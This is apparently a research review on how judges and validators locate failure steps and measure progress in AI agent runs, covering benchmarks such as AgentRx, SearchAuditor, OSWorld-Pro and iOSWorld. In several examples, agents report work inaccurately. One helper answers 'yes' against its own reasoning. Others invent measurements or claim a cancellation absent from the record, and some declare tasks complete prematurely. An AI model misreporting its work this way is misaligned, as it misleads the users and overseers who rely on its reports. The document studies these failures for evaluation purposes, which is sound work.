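*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a coordinating agent had to find an actor who owned a radio station. The agent first asked a helper for notable American character actors and got Charlie Chaplin after four rounds of searching. It repeated the question and got Marlon Brando after four more. It asked who owned the station only after these two attempts, and another helper found Bill McCutcheon. When asked to confirm that McCutcheon was an actor, that helper reasoned that he was a software engineer but still answered "yes". The agent's final answer, Bill McCutcheon, was correct.

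A validator that checked whether the helper's answer agreed with its reasoning would correctly return "violated", but none of the definitions of a failure step applies, because the run did not fail.

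## Do step-level checks find the step that went wrong?

The fairest test is to give the same judge the same failed runs with and without the check results. Barke and colleagues ran this test on AgentRx's 170 runs. In one version, the judge reads only the task, the run and the list of failure kinds. In the others, it also reads the violation log, the checklist of yes/no questions about those kinds, or both.

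The table shows step accuracy, the percentage of runs in which the judge named the exact step that the annotators chose. GPT-5 was the judge, and each figure averages three attempts.

| Runs | Judge alone | With violations | With checklist | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (39) | 29.9 | 42.7 | 30.8 | 39.3 |
| Flash (42) | 80.2 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 80.2 |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 35.6 |
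| Two earlier datasets (45) | 51.9 | 61.5 | 55.6 | 61.5 |

The violations on their own helped in two of the four groups. With them, the judge found the right step in about five more τ-bench runs and about four more runs from the earlier datasets. On Flash and Magentic-One, the gain was less than one run each. Flash's best result came from the checklist without violations, but Flash runs have a median of only three steps, and the judge alone already found the right step in most of them.

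Of the 170 runs, the judge was right in about 83 when it wasn't given the violations and about 94 when it was. The groups are small, so even the largest gain is uncertain. Even if the violations corrected the judge's answers in five τ-bench runs and made none wrong, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

The gain also depends on the judge and on what else it is given. Adding violations gave GPT-5 about 11 more correct runs without the checklist and about 6 more with it. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the gain was about 2 runs without the checklist and 11 with it. All four overall gains are positive, but o3 without the checklist scored slightly lower on τ-bench with the violations (27.4 percent) than without them (29.1 percent).

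Poor violations can make the judge less accurate than it would be with none. On the earlier datasets, violations from AgentRx's one-shot mode lowered accuracy from 51.9 to 47.4 percent, although that figure varied a good deal between attempts. In the other three groups, when the judge had only violations to help it, accuracy with one-shot generation was within two points of accuracy with step-by-step generation.

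### What the 75 percent measures

Barke and colleagues' headline result is a much larger average improvement, 75 percent, in locating the step that went wrong. The baseline is an adapted version of the method that Zhang and colleagues published with Who&When, and the improvement is AgentRx's gain over it. The adapted version found the right step in 18.8 percent of the τ-bench runs, 64.3 percent of the Flash runs and 32.6 percent of the runs from earlier datasets.

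GPT-5 alone, without any violations to read, already beat the earlier method in all three groups. On Flash, it beat that method by almost 16 points, compared with 18 for AgentRx. The rest of AgentRx's gain comes from the checklist, because the Flash score Barke and colleagues report for AgentRx is the 82.5 percent the judge reached without violations. Adding only the violations to the same judge gives an average relative improvement of about 17 percent across the four groups.

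The violations helped the judge recognize some kinds of failure more than others. On τ-bench, they raised the share of misread tool outputs it classified correctly from 67 to 100 percent. But the judge never recognized the most common kind of failure, an under-specified request, which was the decisive problem in 13 of the 39 runs. In one of these, the user wanted a black lamp, the shop had several, and the task didn't say which. A check on the agent's actions may find nothing wrong in such a run, because the gap is in the request. These figures cover only how the judge classified failures, and it could still have named the right step when it got the kind wrong.

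Step accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing where the labeled steps usually fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that on one set of retail runs, always naming the last step was right 96 percent of the time. It therefore scores each method by its margin over the best of three fixed guesses (the first, middle or last step). Barke and colleagues report no such baseline, so the 42.7 percent alone doesn't show how much of the judge's accuracy comes from reading the run. The comparison with and without violations is safer, since both versions are scored against the same labels.

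### AgentRx on web searches

AgentRx gave mixed results in a larger test by another group. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs, averaging 73 messages each, by agents that answer questions by searching the web. One annotator labeled each run after a language model had suggested where the error might be. The researchers adapted AgentRx to the search tools and compared it with simpler judges and their own system, SearchAuditor. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

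| Model | Whole run at once | Step by step, stopping at the first decisive error | AgentRx | SearchAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.9 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8 | 22.7 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.1 | 23.1 | 35.4 | 39.9 |

With two of the models, AgentRx scored about three points higher than the judge that reads the whole run, but with GPT-5.5 it scored about one point lower. The choice of model made a larger difference, with the whole-run judge scoring 9.5 points higher on GPT-5.5 than on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This test is harder to interpret than Barke and colleagues' own, because the two methods use different prompts and the people who adapted AgentRx were proposing a rival method.

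AgentRx also has little to base conditions on in web search runs, because the agents had only two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages, and no policy document. The most common cause of failure (27.2 percent) was mishandling candidate answers, for example by settling on one that fitted only the most obvious clues. An agent can do this while making every tool call correctly. A useful condition, such as "the chosen candidate fits every clue", would have to come from the question.

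SearchAuditor includes a check of this kind. The same model audits each run in three ways:

1. It reads the run freely and gives a diagnosis.
2. It splits the question into requirements. If the evidence doesn't support one of them, it looks for the earliest decision at which the agent committed itself without checking.
3. It writes a minimal plan for answering the question, then goes through the run in order to find the decision that put the agent on the path to failure.

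A final call to the model compares the three reports with the messages around each suggested step and chooses one.

Three audits use more computation than one, which could explain the improvement. To test this, Liang and colleagues replaced the second and third audits with more copies of the first, keeping the number of calls the same. They used GPT-5.5 on 300 of the runs.

| Audits | Step accuracy |
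|---|---|
| All three | 49.0% |
| Requirements audit replaced | 47.7% |
| Plan audit replaced | 45.0% |
| Both replaced | 46.0% |

The requirements audit is the closest of the three to a set of written conditions, but replacing it lowered accuracy by only four runs out of 300. Replacing both special audits lowered it by nine. Replacing the plan audit alone lowered accuracy more than replacing both, which suggests that differences of a few runs are partly noise. The final comparison mattered at least as much, since using a simple vote among the three reports instead lowered accuracy to 44.3 percent.

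Another way to test a diagnosis is to see whether it helps the agent succeed, which doesn't depend on anyone's label for the failure step. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) names this as the next step for work on locating failures. Liang and colleagues tried it on new questions by cutting each failed run at the predicted step, adding the proposed repair as a message, and letting the agent continue. The table shows how many of 213 failed runs by an agent using the model Kimi-K2.6 then reached the right answer.

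| Intervention | Runs rescued |
|---|---|
| Start again from the beginning | 20 |
| Resume at SearchAuditor's step with a general hint to reconsider | 12 |
| Resume with the whole-run judge's repair | 9 |
| Resume with AgentRx's repair | 13 |
| Resume with SearchAuditor's repair | 37 |

AgentRx's repairs rescued fewer runs than starting again. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a resumed run keeps everything the agent did before the point where it resumes, including any error the diagnosis missed. The general hint used the same steps as SearchAuditor's repairs but rescued a third as many runs, so knowing the step was not enough.

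### Reading steps without written conditions

A judge can examine a run step by step without any conditions written for that run. Mohammadi tested this on a simulated refund desk, where each fault was inserted at a known step, so the labels are indisputable. The judge's only guide was the desk's general procedure.

When told to check each step, the judge detected 209 faults across five of the six fault types and named the correct step for all of them. In the sixth type, the agent stopped too early. The judge often named the step that should have come next, which counted as a miss because that step wasn't in the run. Overall, the judge detected and correctly located 72 percent of the 300 faults.

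This judge had more to read than the one that read only the request and the reply, and it had different instructions. Mohammadi tested these two differences separately on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged. The last column gives the share of faulty runs the judge flagged minus the share of matching correct runs it flagged.

| What the judge read | Instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|
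| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 points |
| Request and reply | Check each step | About 0 points |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 69 points |
| All steps | Check each step | 100 points |

Most of the gain came from showing the judge the steps. Telling it to check each one helped it catch subtler faults, such as in 50 runs where the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. The judge flagged 6 of these runs when asked about the reply and all 50 when told to check each step. Taking a majority vote over three readings took three times as long and brought no measurable gain.

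Even when told to check each step, the judge missed 41 of 50 invented promises in the final reply. In one run, the agent claimed to have canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge reviewed all six steps and approved the run. A condition such as "every action mentioned in the reply appears in a tool output" would point the judge to this mismatch, but Mohammadi did not test a separate check of the reply.

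Real failures were also harder to catch than inserted ones. When a language model operated the refund desk, a rule-based program found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then stopped, sending a reply that read as if the case were settled.

Splitting up a run may matter more for long runs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) is by Madvil, Dym and colleagues at Deepchecks, a company that makes evaluation software. Their system has GPT-5.4 grade each model call and tool call separately on general qualities, such as sound reasoning and following instructions. It also grades the agent as a whole on its planning and use of tools. They tested it on TRAIL, a set of 148 runs in which annotators had marked 841 errors.

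| Share of flagged places that matched a marked error | Research questions | Software problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 grading each call separately | 82.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 reading the whole run at once | 29.2% | 7.0% |

The gap could come from splitting the run or from the many additional calls, and Madvil and colleagues do not separate the two. It can't come from a better model, because both rows use the same one, or from written conditions, because the grading uses the same general qualities for every run. Part of the gap may also come from copying errors. The whole-run judge has to copy the right identifier out of a very long log, whereas a judge that receives one call at a time can't attach its verdict to the wrong one.

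These percentages also measure precision against any marked error, not step accuracy. The average run has almost six marked errors, so a system can score well without finding the critical one. The labels are sometimes inconsistent too. In one run, the agent repeatedly sent a badly formed scroll command, and the annotators marked the error sometimes on the model call that wrote the command and sometimes on the tool call that failed.

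*Error Trace Regression* measures how unusual each step is compared with successful runs and estimates from this where a failure began, without using conditions or a judge's reading of each step. On three agent tests, it identified 81 percent of the root-cause steps, compared with 47 percent for a method based on the probability the model assigned to its own output. Unlike AgentRx, it needs successful runs for comparison.

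### Causes and symptoms

A judge that looks at steps separately can be misled by an inherited error. In one of Madvil and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video, but it never found them and answered with invented numbers. The judge gave the final step only 2 out of 5, but explained that the agent had "complied fully with all formatting and content requirements". The final step did present the numbers correctly, but they were wrong because of an earlier step.

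Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, argue that a method should therefore trace how errors pass from one step to another. Their system first writes down how the agents should have approached the task. It uses the question, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong answer for this, but none of the steps in between, so the agents' mistaken reasoning can't influence it. It then picks out suspicious steps and labels the relation between each pair. For the original lunch order, some of the labels might be:

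| Earlier step | Later step | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: save "18 people confirmed" | 4: look up the price | No influence | Step 4 doesn't inherit the error |
| 3: save "18 people confirmed" | 5: order 18 lunches | Follow-up | The blame for step 5 goes back to step 3 |
| 5: order 18 lunches | 6: report the order | Follow-up | The blame for step 6 goes back through step 5 to step 3 |

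Other labels mark a step that introduces a new error, corrects an earlier one, or produces something that no later step uses. The system keeps up to three candidate steps and asks the model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. It chooses the earliest step that gets a yes and compares it with the neighboring steps. The system doesn't run the task again with the correction, so the model only predicts what would have happened.

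On Who&When, FALAT's best step accuracy was 46.0 percent for the automatically assembled teams and 29.1 percent for Magentic-One. With the model MiniMax 2.5, it scored 46.0 and 25.9 percent, while CHIEF, an earlier method, scored 37.3 and 17.0 percent. Rafi and colleagues then tested FALAT with parts removed, using GPT-5.4-Mini.

| Version | Assembled teams (126 runs) | Magentic-One (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|
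| Complete system | 42.0% | 22.2% |
| Without labeled relations between steps | 37.3% | 18.8% |
| Without the written expectation | 36.5% | 22.4% |
| Without summaries at several levels of detail | 31.7% | 17.2% |

Tracing the relations helped by about six runs in the first group and two in the second. Summarizing the run in short sections helped more, by about 13 and 3 runs. The written expectation, which is the part most like a condition, helped only with the assembled teams, whose runs have at most ten steps. Rafi and colleagues don't report how GPT-5.4-Mini does as a plain judge, so the gain from the whole system is unknown.

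A violation log has the same problem with inherited errors. AgentRx's log records the step and evidence for each violation but not which violations led to others. In the Magentic-One run with the missing PDF, the judge blamed a late content-policy block, and tracing relations between steps might have prevented that mistake. The Flash run with the connection fault needed better conditions rather than this tracing.

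A judge that stops at the first error avoids picking a later symptom of it, but can pick a mistake that didn't matter. In Liang and colleagues' test, the judge that stopped at the first error it considered decisive was 6 to 9 points less accurate than the one that read the whole run. The judge in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) considers the whole run but is told to choose the earlier step when a later one only repeats or amplifies the same mistake.

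*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that using a stronger model, GPT-5.1, did not consistently improve accuracy across the methods it tested. Many of the model's answers named a later step in the right chain of errors, such as submitting the final answer. Some of these misses may come more from disagreement over what counts as the failure step than from misreading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, the judge's accuracy rose to 85 percent on one set of runs and 31 percent on another after it was told which step counts as decisive when an agent leaves something out.

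SDP also marks where a run got stuck. Jeong and colleagues report these places but don't compare them with failure steps chosen by people. The two can easily differ. For example, when a TravelPlanner run stalls at a dinner that would exceed the budget, the choice that needs to change may be an expensive hotel that the validator certified several conditions earlier.

### Raising the alarm during a run

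Most of these tests contain only failed runs, so a judge can do well on them even if it can't recognize a correct run. Mohammadi's smallest judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, located 74 percent of the inserted faults, slightly more than the larger judge's 72 percent, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs as faulty. Barke and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for AgentRx on correct runs.

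False alarms matter most when a check operates during the run, because each one interrupts an agent that is working correctly. They also accumulate across steps. If a judge wrongly objected at 5 percent of steps and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt about 40 percent of sound ten-step runs.

*AgentForesight* trained a 7-billion-parameter model for this task on about 2,300 runs covering math, coding and general agent problems. The researchers created some of the failed runs by inserting an error into a successful run and letting the agents continue. For the other failed runs, language models proposed a failure step and voted on it.

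The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from pairs of partial runs that differ by one step. The right answer is to continue just before the error and to raise an alarm just after it. In the second, it earned a reward for naming the step, with partial credit for coming close. With k̂ as the predicted step and k* as the labeled one, that part of the reward is

r = exp(−(k̂ − k*)² / 2σ²)

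The reward is 1 for an exact match and falls toward 0 with distance, at a rate set by σ.

| Auditor | Sound runs with a false alarm | Step accuracy on failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% |

The much larger DeepSeek model was almost as good at finding the step, but it would have interrupted more than 40% of sound runs. Neither model used written conditions, so the difference comes from the training. Training raised the small model's score on a combined measure of precision and recall from 21.1 to 66.4 out of 100.

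The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in ordinary use. The researchers kept a successful run as "sound" only if it contained no invalid tool calls and every step fitted its purpose. Zhao and colleagues found that real successes often include errors that the agent corrected. An auditor that mistakes such an error for a decisive one would stop an agent that was about to fix it.

The results on Who&When, which the model had not trained on, are also hard to interpret. *AgentForesight* reports a step accuracy of 57.69 percent for its model and 38.10 percent for GPT-4.1, but these percentages can't come from the same number of runs. The first fits 15 correct out of 26, and the second fits 16 out of 42. Each figure probably covers only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. If so, the trained model found about as many failure steps as GPT-4.1, and its advantage was that it raised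 fewer alarms at the wrong step, 11 compared with 26.

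## How much progress did a failed run make?

SDP measures a failed run's progress by the certified fraction, which is the share of planned conditions that the validator certified before the run stopped. Jeong and colleagues report that the validator certified 44 percent of the plan in failed TravelPlanner runs. In failed MuSiQue runs, it certified 60 to 64 percent of the hops, which are the facts an agent has to chain together to answer a question.

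These figures don't show that the MuSiQue runs got further, because they have different denominators. The MuSiQue figure covers only hops, but each plan also has a condition for the answer and another for the goal. A run that certifies two of three hops has completed 67 percent of its hops but only 40 percent of its five conditions. Jeong and colleagues also don't say how many runs they averaged, or whether they included runs in which the validator certified everything but the benchmark rejected the result, which would be failed runs with a fraction of 100 percent.

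The paper also reports that runs on longer chains certify more hops before failing. This is partly because longer chains have more hops to certify. An average of 60 percent of the hops is 1.2 hops on two-hop questions and 2.4 on four-hop questions.

### A three-day trip

The TravelPlanner plan for three days in one city has 11 conditions: the outbound journey, the hotel, meals on each day, attractions on each day, the return journey, the budget and the final format. Failures were concentrated at the hotel and the return journey. The paper lists the return journey after the meals and attractions, but it also says that large shared costs come before daily details, which would put the return journey earlier. The fraction depends heavily on this order.

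| The run stops at | Return journey after meals and attractions | Return journey before them |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel | 1/11 (9%) | 1/11 (9%) |
| The return journey | 8/11 (73%) | 2/11 (18%) |

A run that scores 73 percent has met six more conditions than one that scores 18 percent, but it may be no closer to a usable trip. It still can't get the traveler home, and it may have spent the money for the fare on restaurants.

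An average may not be close to any individual run. If 45 percent of failed three-day runs stopped at the hotel, with 9 percent of conditions certified, and the rest stopped at a late return journey, with 73 percent certified, the average would be 44 percent. If the return journey came early, these two kinds of failure couldn't produce that average, because even on the longest trips a run that stopped at the return journey would have certified only 6 of 23 conditions, or 26 percent. So either the return journey came late or many runs stopped somewhere else.

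The score also depends on the number of conditions. TravelPlanner treats a day's three meals as one condition. If each meal were a separate condition, the plan would have 17 conditions, and the same two failures would score 6 and 82 percent instead of 9 and 73.

### Lost work, hard steps and changed plans

Once SDP certifies a condition, the condition stays certified even if it later becomes false. If the agent in the boil-water run had emptied the pot after attempt 6, SDP would still have counted "the pot contains water" as progress.

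Every condition also has the same weight, so walking to the kitchen counts as much as boiling the water. In one run from *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate a simulated iPhone, GPT-5.4 had to book a ride. It reported the fare and arrival time correctly but never pressed the final "Request" button, so no ride was booked. The run still scored 0.80 on its list of criteria.

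An agent that takes an unexpected route can get too little credit, because VALIDATE counts conditions from the front of the plan and stops at the first unmet one. Suppose the lunch agent got the right headcount by messaging the workshop's organizer. It would never satisfy "the sign-up sheet for Friday's workshop is open", so its correct headcount would earn no credit until the agent wrote a new plan.

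A new plan changes the total number of conditions, so the certified fraction can fall even when the agent has lost no progress. When the stove turned out to be broken, the boil-water agent had certified four of seven conditions, or 57 percent. If REPLAN replaced the remaining three with four that led through the foundry, the fraction would fall to 4/8, or 50 percent.

The two published averages avoid this last problem because the task, not the model, sets the number of conditions. They therefore give little evidence about plans that a model writes freely, as in ScienceWorld. That simulator awards partial credit for milestones, so Jeong and colleagues could have compared the certified fraction with an independent measure of progress, but they don't report such a comparison.

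### Four labels for every step

A more detailed record can show why a condition was not met. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 computer tasks, such as adding a closing slide to a presentation, into 2,814 subgoals, which serve the same purpose as conditions. The agents used the computer through its screen, as a person would. Annotators answered four questions about each step of a recorded run.

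| Label | Question | Answer for "click the New Slide button" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which subgoal is the agent working on? | Create a slide at the end |
| Feasibility | Can the agent complete it in this environment? | Yes, if the program and file allow it |
| Progression | Did the step visibly advance it? | Yes, if the click creates the slide |
| Completion | Did the step fully achieve it for the first time? | Yes, if the required slide now exists |

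The feasibility label distinguishes an agent's failure from an impossible request, such as a request to choose a menu option that doesn't exist. The progression label counts partial work, but usually not rechecking something already confirmed. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task and produced 67,264 labels.

In these runs, the agents completed 65.3 percent of the subgoals and made some progress on another 8.4 percent. They tried 1.1 percent without making progress, tried 2.0 percent that were impossible, and never attempted the remaining 23.1 percent. Reporting only the fraction completed, 65 percent, would hide the differences among the other subgoals.

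Because this labeling is expensive, Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. The table compares the judge they chose, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a human reviewer who labeled the same steps independently. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Label | GPT-5.6-Sol | Human reviewer |
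|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasibility | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Progression | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completion | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognizing a completed subgoal, but much worse at telling whether the agent was getting closer or could succeed at all. It answered "not feasible" 5.1 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for people. Its completion score is somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues scored each label only where the judge had got the earlier ones right. Over a whole run, the judge was right about the final status of 94.1 percent of subgoals, and its estimate of the share completed was off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for the human reviewer.

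This is accurate enough to reveal differences between agents that don't appear in task scores. The first two columns come from the paper. The last column is a rough estimate based on them, and it assumes that failed tasks had as many subgoals as successful ones. If failed tasks had more, the true figures would be higher.

| Agent | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Estimated share completed in failed runs |
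|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | 73% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.8 finished the most tasks, but GPT-5.6-Luna seems to have got much further in the ones it failed. Someone who can finish incomplete tasks by hand might therefore prefer Luna. However, the judge came from the same model family as Luna and may have favored it. The three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places on subgoals. Wang and colleagues play down the risk of favoritism because four Claude models beat the model used as the judge, but that result was for whole tasks, not subgoals.

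OSWorld-Pro also avoids some of the hard cases. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on the one before, which largely rules out alternative orders. After a restart, annotators credit a completion only in the final attempt. But the labeling rules let a step target only the current subgoal or the next one, so they don't cover an agent that moves on to saving the presentation and then goes back to correct the slide's title.

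### Current and attained progress

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, let progress go down. They split each of 165 web tasks into subgoals that a reviewer could verify from screenshots and the state of the site. Current progress after step t is

P(t) = subgoals verified after step t ÷ all subgoals

Attained progress is the highest value that P has reached so far. Suppose an agent has completed three of four subgoals by step 6 and then overwrites a date it had entered correctly. Its current progress falls to 50 percent, while its attained progress stays at 75 percent. A developer can see from the gap that the agent was able to do the work but didn't preserve it. A reviewer can also credit subgoals in any order, which VALIDATE doesn't allow.

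The agent in the main analysis used GPT-5.5, with a running memory and, for most tasks, written guidance on the procedure. It failed 102 tasks, and Gan and colleagues could measure progress in 40 of the runs that hit the limit of 25 actions. The highest verified progress in these 40 runs averaged 56.2 percent. Eight runs reached at least 80 percent, and none reached 100. Without figures for progress at the end of each run, these results don't show how much work the agent undid.

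The agent's memory also included its own estimate of progress, which was at least 80 percent in 18 of the 102 failed runs and 100 percent in seven. Gan and colleagues contrast those seven runs with the 40 that hit the limit, none of which had a verified completion. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because an agent that records 100 percent will often stop before the limit, so the seven runs may not be among the 40.

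Some claims of completion may also be partly right. In one run, the agent found that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about 3 hours 24 minutes, as the task required, and reported full progress by step 4. It then failed because it repeatedly sent its final answer in an invalid format. In another run, it entered the dates for a sales report but stopped without running the report, although its memory recorded substantial progress. A single number from the agent can't distinguish these two kinds of failure.

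The estimates rose by an average of 23.6 points after the first action and 19.0 after the second, but only 4.2 after the sixth. Opening the right page may really complete a large share of the subgoals. If so, a run can reach 40 percent before any difficult step.

### Asking the agent how far it has got

Agents don't always overstate their progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked customer-service agents to end each message with a label for the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. A program determined the correct label by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the simulated phone service. If the agent had not yet changed anything, either of the first two labels counted as correct.

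Of 11 models tested on the full set of telecom tasks, four almost never gave a label. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right label at least 90 percent of the time before acting and 87 percent after completion, but only 6 to 12 percent of the time in the middle of a task.

Most of the mistakes understated progress. For the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong mid-task labels named a stage the agent had already left, and 10 to 18 percent claimed completion too soon. The wording of the labels may explain part of this. An agent that has repaired one fault and is about to repair another could reasonably call itself "ready to act", and the runs in which every mid-task label was wrong were concentrated in tasks with several faults.

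Some newer models instead underestimated progress on completed tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified the stage correctly 74 to 100 percent of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48 to 64 percent of the time once it was complete, when every wrong label named an earlier stage. The agents may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved, but Wang, Wang and Wu say their data can't establish caution as the cause.

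Premature claims of completion are less common but can do more damage, because many agent systems let the model decide when to stop. In one run, the customer's connection had to reach 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5, declared the task done, and the software ended the run.

### Credit from a single screenshot

Jang and colleagues tested two ways of using a separate judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, to check the lists of criteria in iOSWorld. In one, the judge read the whole run. In the other, it looked at each step separately, and a criterion counted as met if any one step seemed to satisfy it. Four people graded the same 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, which had 1,094 criteria in total.

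| | Whole-run judge | Per-step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with people, task success | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Kappa with people, single criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Criteria wrongly marked as met | 79 | 188 |

People found that the agent had met 67 percent of the criteria, leaving about 360 unmet. The per-step judge therefore accepted about half of these, and the whole-run judge accepted just over a fifth. The average score per run was 0.83 from the per-step judge and 0.70 from people.

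The rule for combining steps can produce this leniency even if the judge rarely errs, because wrong acceptances add up across steps just as false alarms do. If the judge has an independent 2 percent chance of accepting an unmet criterion at each step, it has a 50 percent chance of doing so at least once in 34 steps. Some accepted criteria may also have been met only temporarily, as when the agent put a dish in the basket and later removed it. In both cases, the score behaves like attained progress and can never fall. SDP has a similar bias, because each retry gives VALIDATE another chance to accept a condition by mistake.

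These results don't mean that judging individual steps always inflates progress. The OSWorld-Pro judge also labels every step, but it receives the whole run in one request, so it can check a screenshot against what came before and after. The iOSWorld per-step judge receives one screenshot, the agent's action and the agent's reasoning, which may describe a success that didn't happen.

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, also have a judge read the record of the conversation and tool calls. They write each subgoal as a short note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", run the judge several times on each note, and take the majority verdict. A note about a tool call should be easier to check than one about the quality of an answer. In iOSWorld, the whole-run judge made no mistakes on 27 criteria about taps and selections but was wrong on 15 percent of those about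 reporting or answering. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it can't help if the judge misreads a note the same way every time.

Chong and colleagues assume that an agent can't undo a subgoal, so their measure of progress can't fall. They add a score for speed, the area under the curve of progress over the conversation. In one reminder task, Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 reached the same final progress, but Mistral Nemo scored 0.88 for speed and GPT-5 scored 0.61, because Mistral Nemo called its tools before asking for clarification and GPT-5 asked first. A score that rewards early progress can therefore penalize an agent for checking what the user wants, which is a poor incentive before an action such as ordering 18 lunches. For tasks where early progress doesn't matter, Chong and colleagues offer a simpler measure, final progress divided by the number of turns needed to reach it. The two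 agents tied on this measure.

The individual verdicts can be more useful than the total. Chong and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini 20 times on one airline task. Ten runs had an expected progress of 60 percent, and seven had 40 percent. These scores didn't show what to repair, but the researchers used the verdicts on the separate notes to find that the agent repeatedly failed to cancel a reservation it should have canceled.

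## How often is the validator wrong, and how can it be audited?

A record of conditions and verdicts can be used to locate an error or measure progress only if most of the verdicts are right. Jeong and colleagues admit that VALIDATE sometimes accepts an observation that matches a condition only superficially, but argue that SDP makes VALIDATE's reliability "auditable". Each run includes a verdict on whether the goal was met, which anyone can compare with the actual result if the test has an answer key.

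When VALIDATE certified the goal, the final answer was correct in 79 percent of cases on HotpotQA and 60 percent on MuSiQue. If the agent used up its budget before certification, the system forced it to answer, and only 41 percent of these forced answers were correct on HotpotQA and 19 percent on MuSiQue. Jeong and colleagues conclude that certification carries information beyond what the model could guess from memory. It probably does, but the forced answers also tend to come from harder questions. Many of these runs got stuck because the search never found the right paragraph, so even a crude signal, such as whether the search returned anything relevant, would partly separate certified answers from forced ones.

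Jeong and colleagues describe the runs in which VALIDATE accepted the whole chain but the answer was wrong as "a small, identifiable subset". They don't give its size, but their other figures allow an estimate. Let x be the share of MuSiQue runs that ended with a certified goal, and suppose that 60 percent of these were correct and that all other runs ended with a forced answer. Overall, 41.4 percent of the answers were correct, so

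0.60x + 0.19(1 − x) = 0.414

which gives x ≈ 0.55. The wrong answers among the certified runs then make up about 22 percent of all runs. The same calculation for HotpotQA gives about 10 percent. Some of these answers may have been right but worded differently from the answer key. Even so, a fifth of all runs isn't a small subset, and nobody can identify those runs without an answer key, which users don't have in ordinary work.

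### Which verdict was wrong?

Comparing results at the end tests all the verdicts together, so a mismatch doesn't show which verdict was wrong, or whether any was. Suppose an agent has to find the country where a film's director was born. VALIDATE accepts the director and the birthplace the agent finds, but the final answer is wrong. VALIDATE may have accepted the director of a remake with the same title, or the birthplace of someone else with the director's name. Or both findings may have been right, and the agent gave the city instead of the country. The comparison can also miss a mistake, since the remake's director may have been born in the same country as the original's director.

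Right and wrong steps often occur in the same run. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 math solutions written by a small model. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2 percent of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9 percent of the steps were right. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in 8,509 human-labeled steps by tool-using agents. Depending on the type of task, 26 to 64 percent of the steps in failed runs were correct, and 4 to 14 percent of the steps in successful runs were incorrect.

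The goal verdict involves little judgment on HotpotQA. VALIDATE rejects non-answers such as "unknown" and then certifies the answer and the goal together. On MuSiQue, it applies more filters, such as a 15-word limit on answers, and uses a language model to check that the answer is consistent with the certified findings. If one of those findings is wrong, an answer consistent with it will usually be wrong too, and it will pass.

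On ScienceWorld, the comparison would not measure the accuracy of the language model's verdicts, because a program certifies the goal by reading the task score. Yet Jeong and colleagues name inaccurate validation as the main cause of failure on that test. The validator there has the most room for error, but the least is known about it because they give no error rate for its intermediate verdicts.

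### Passing a step after two rejections

On AssistantBench, if VALIDATE rejects a step twice in a row, the system passes it anyway as long as the finding has any substantive content. Jeong and colleagues explain that partial data scores higher than endless retries. The policy is sensible for getting a good score, but it means that a "certified" step may be one the validator rejected twice.

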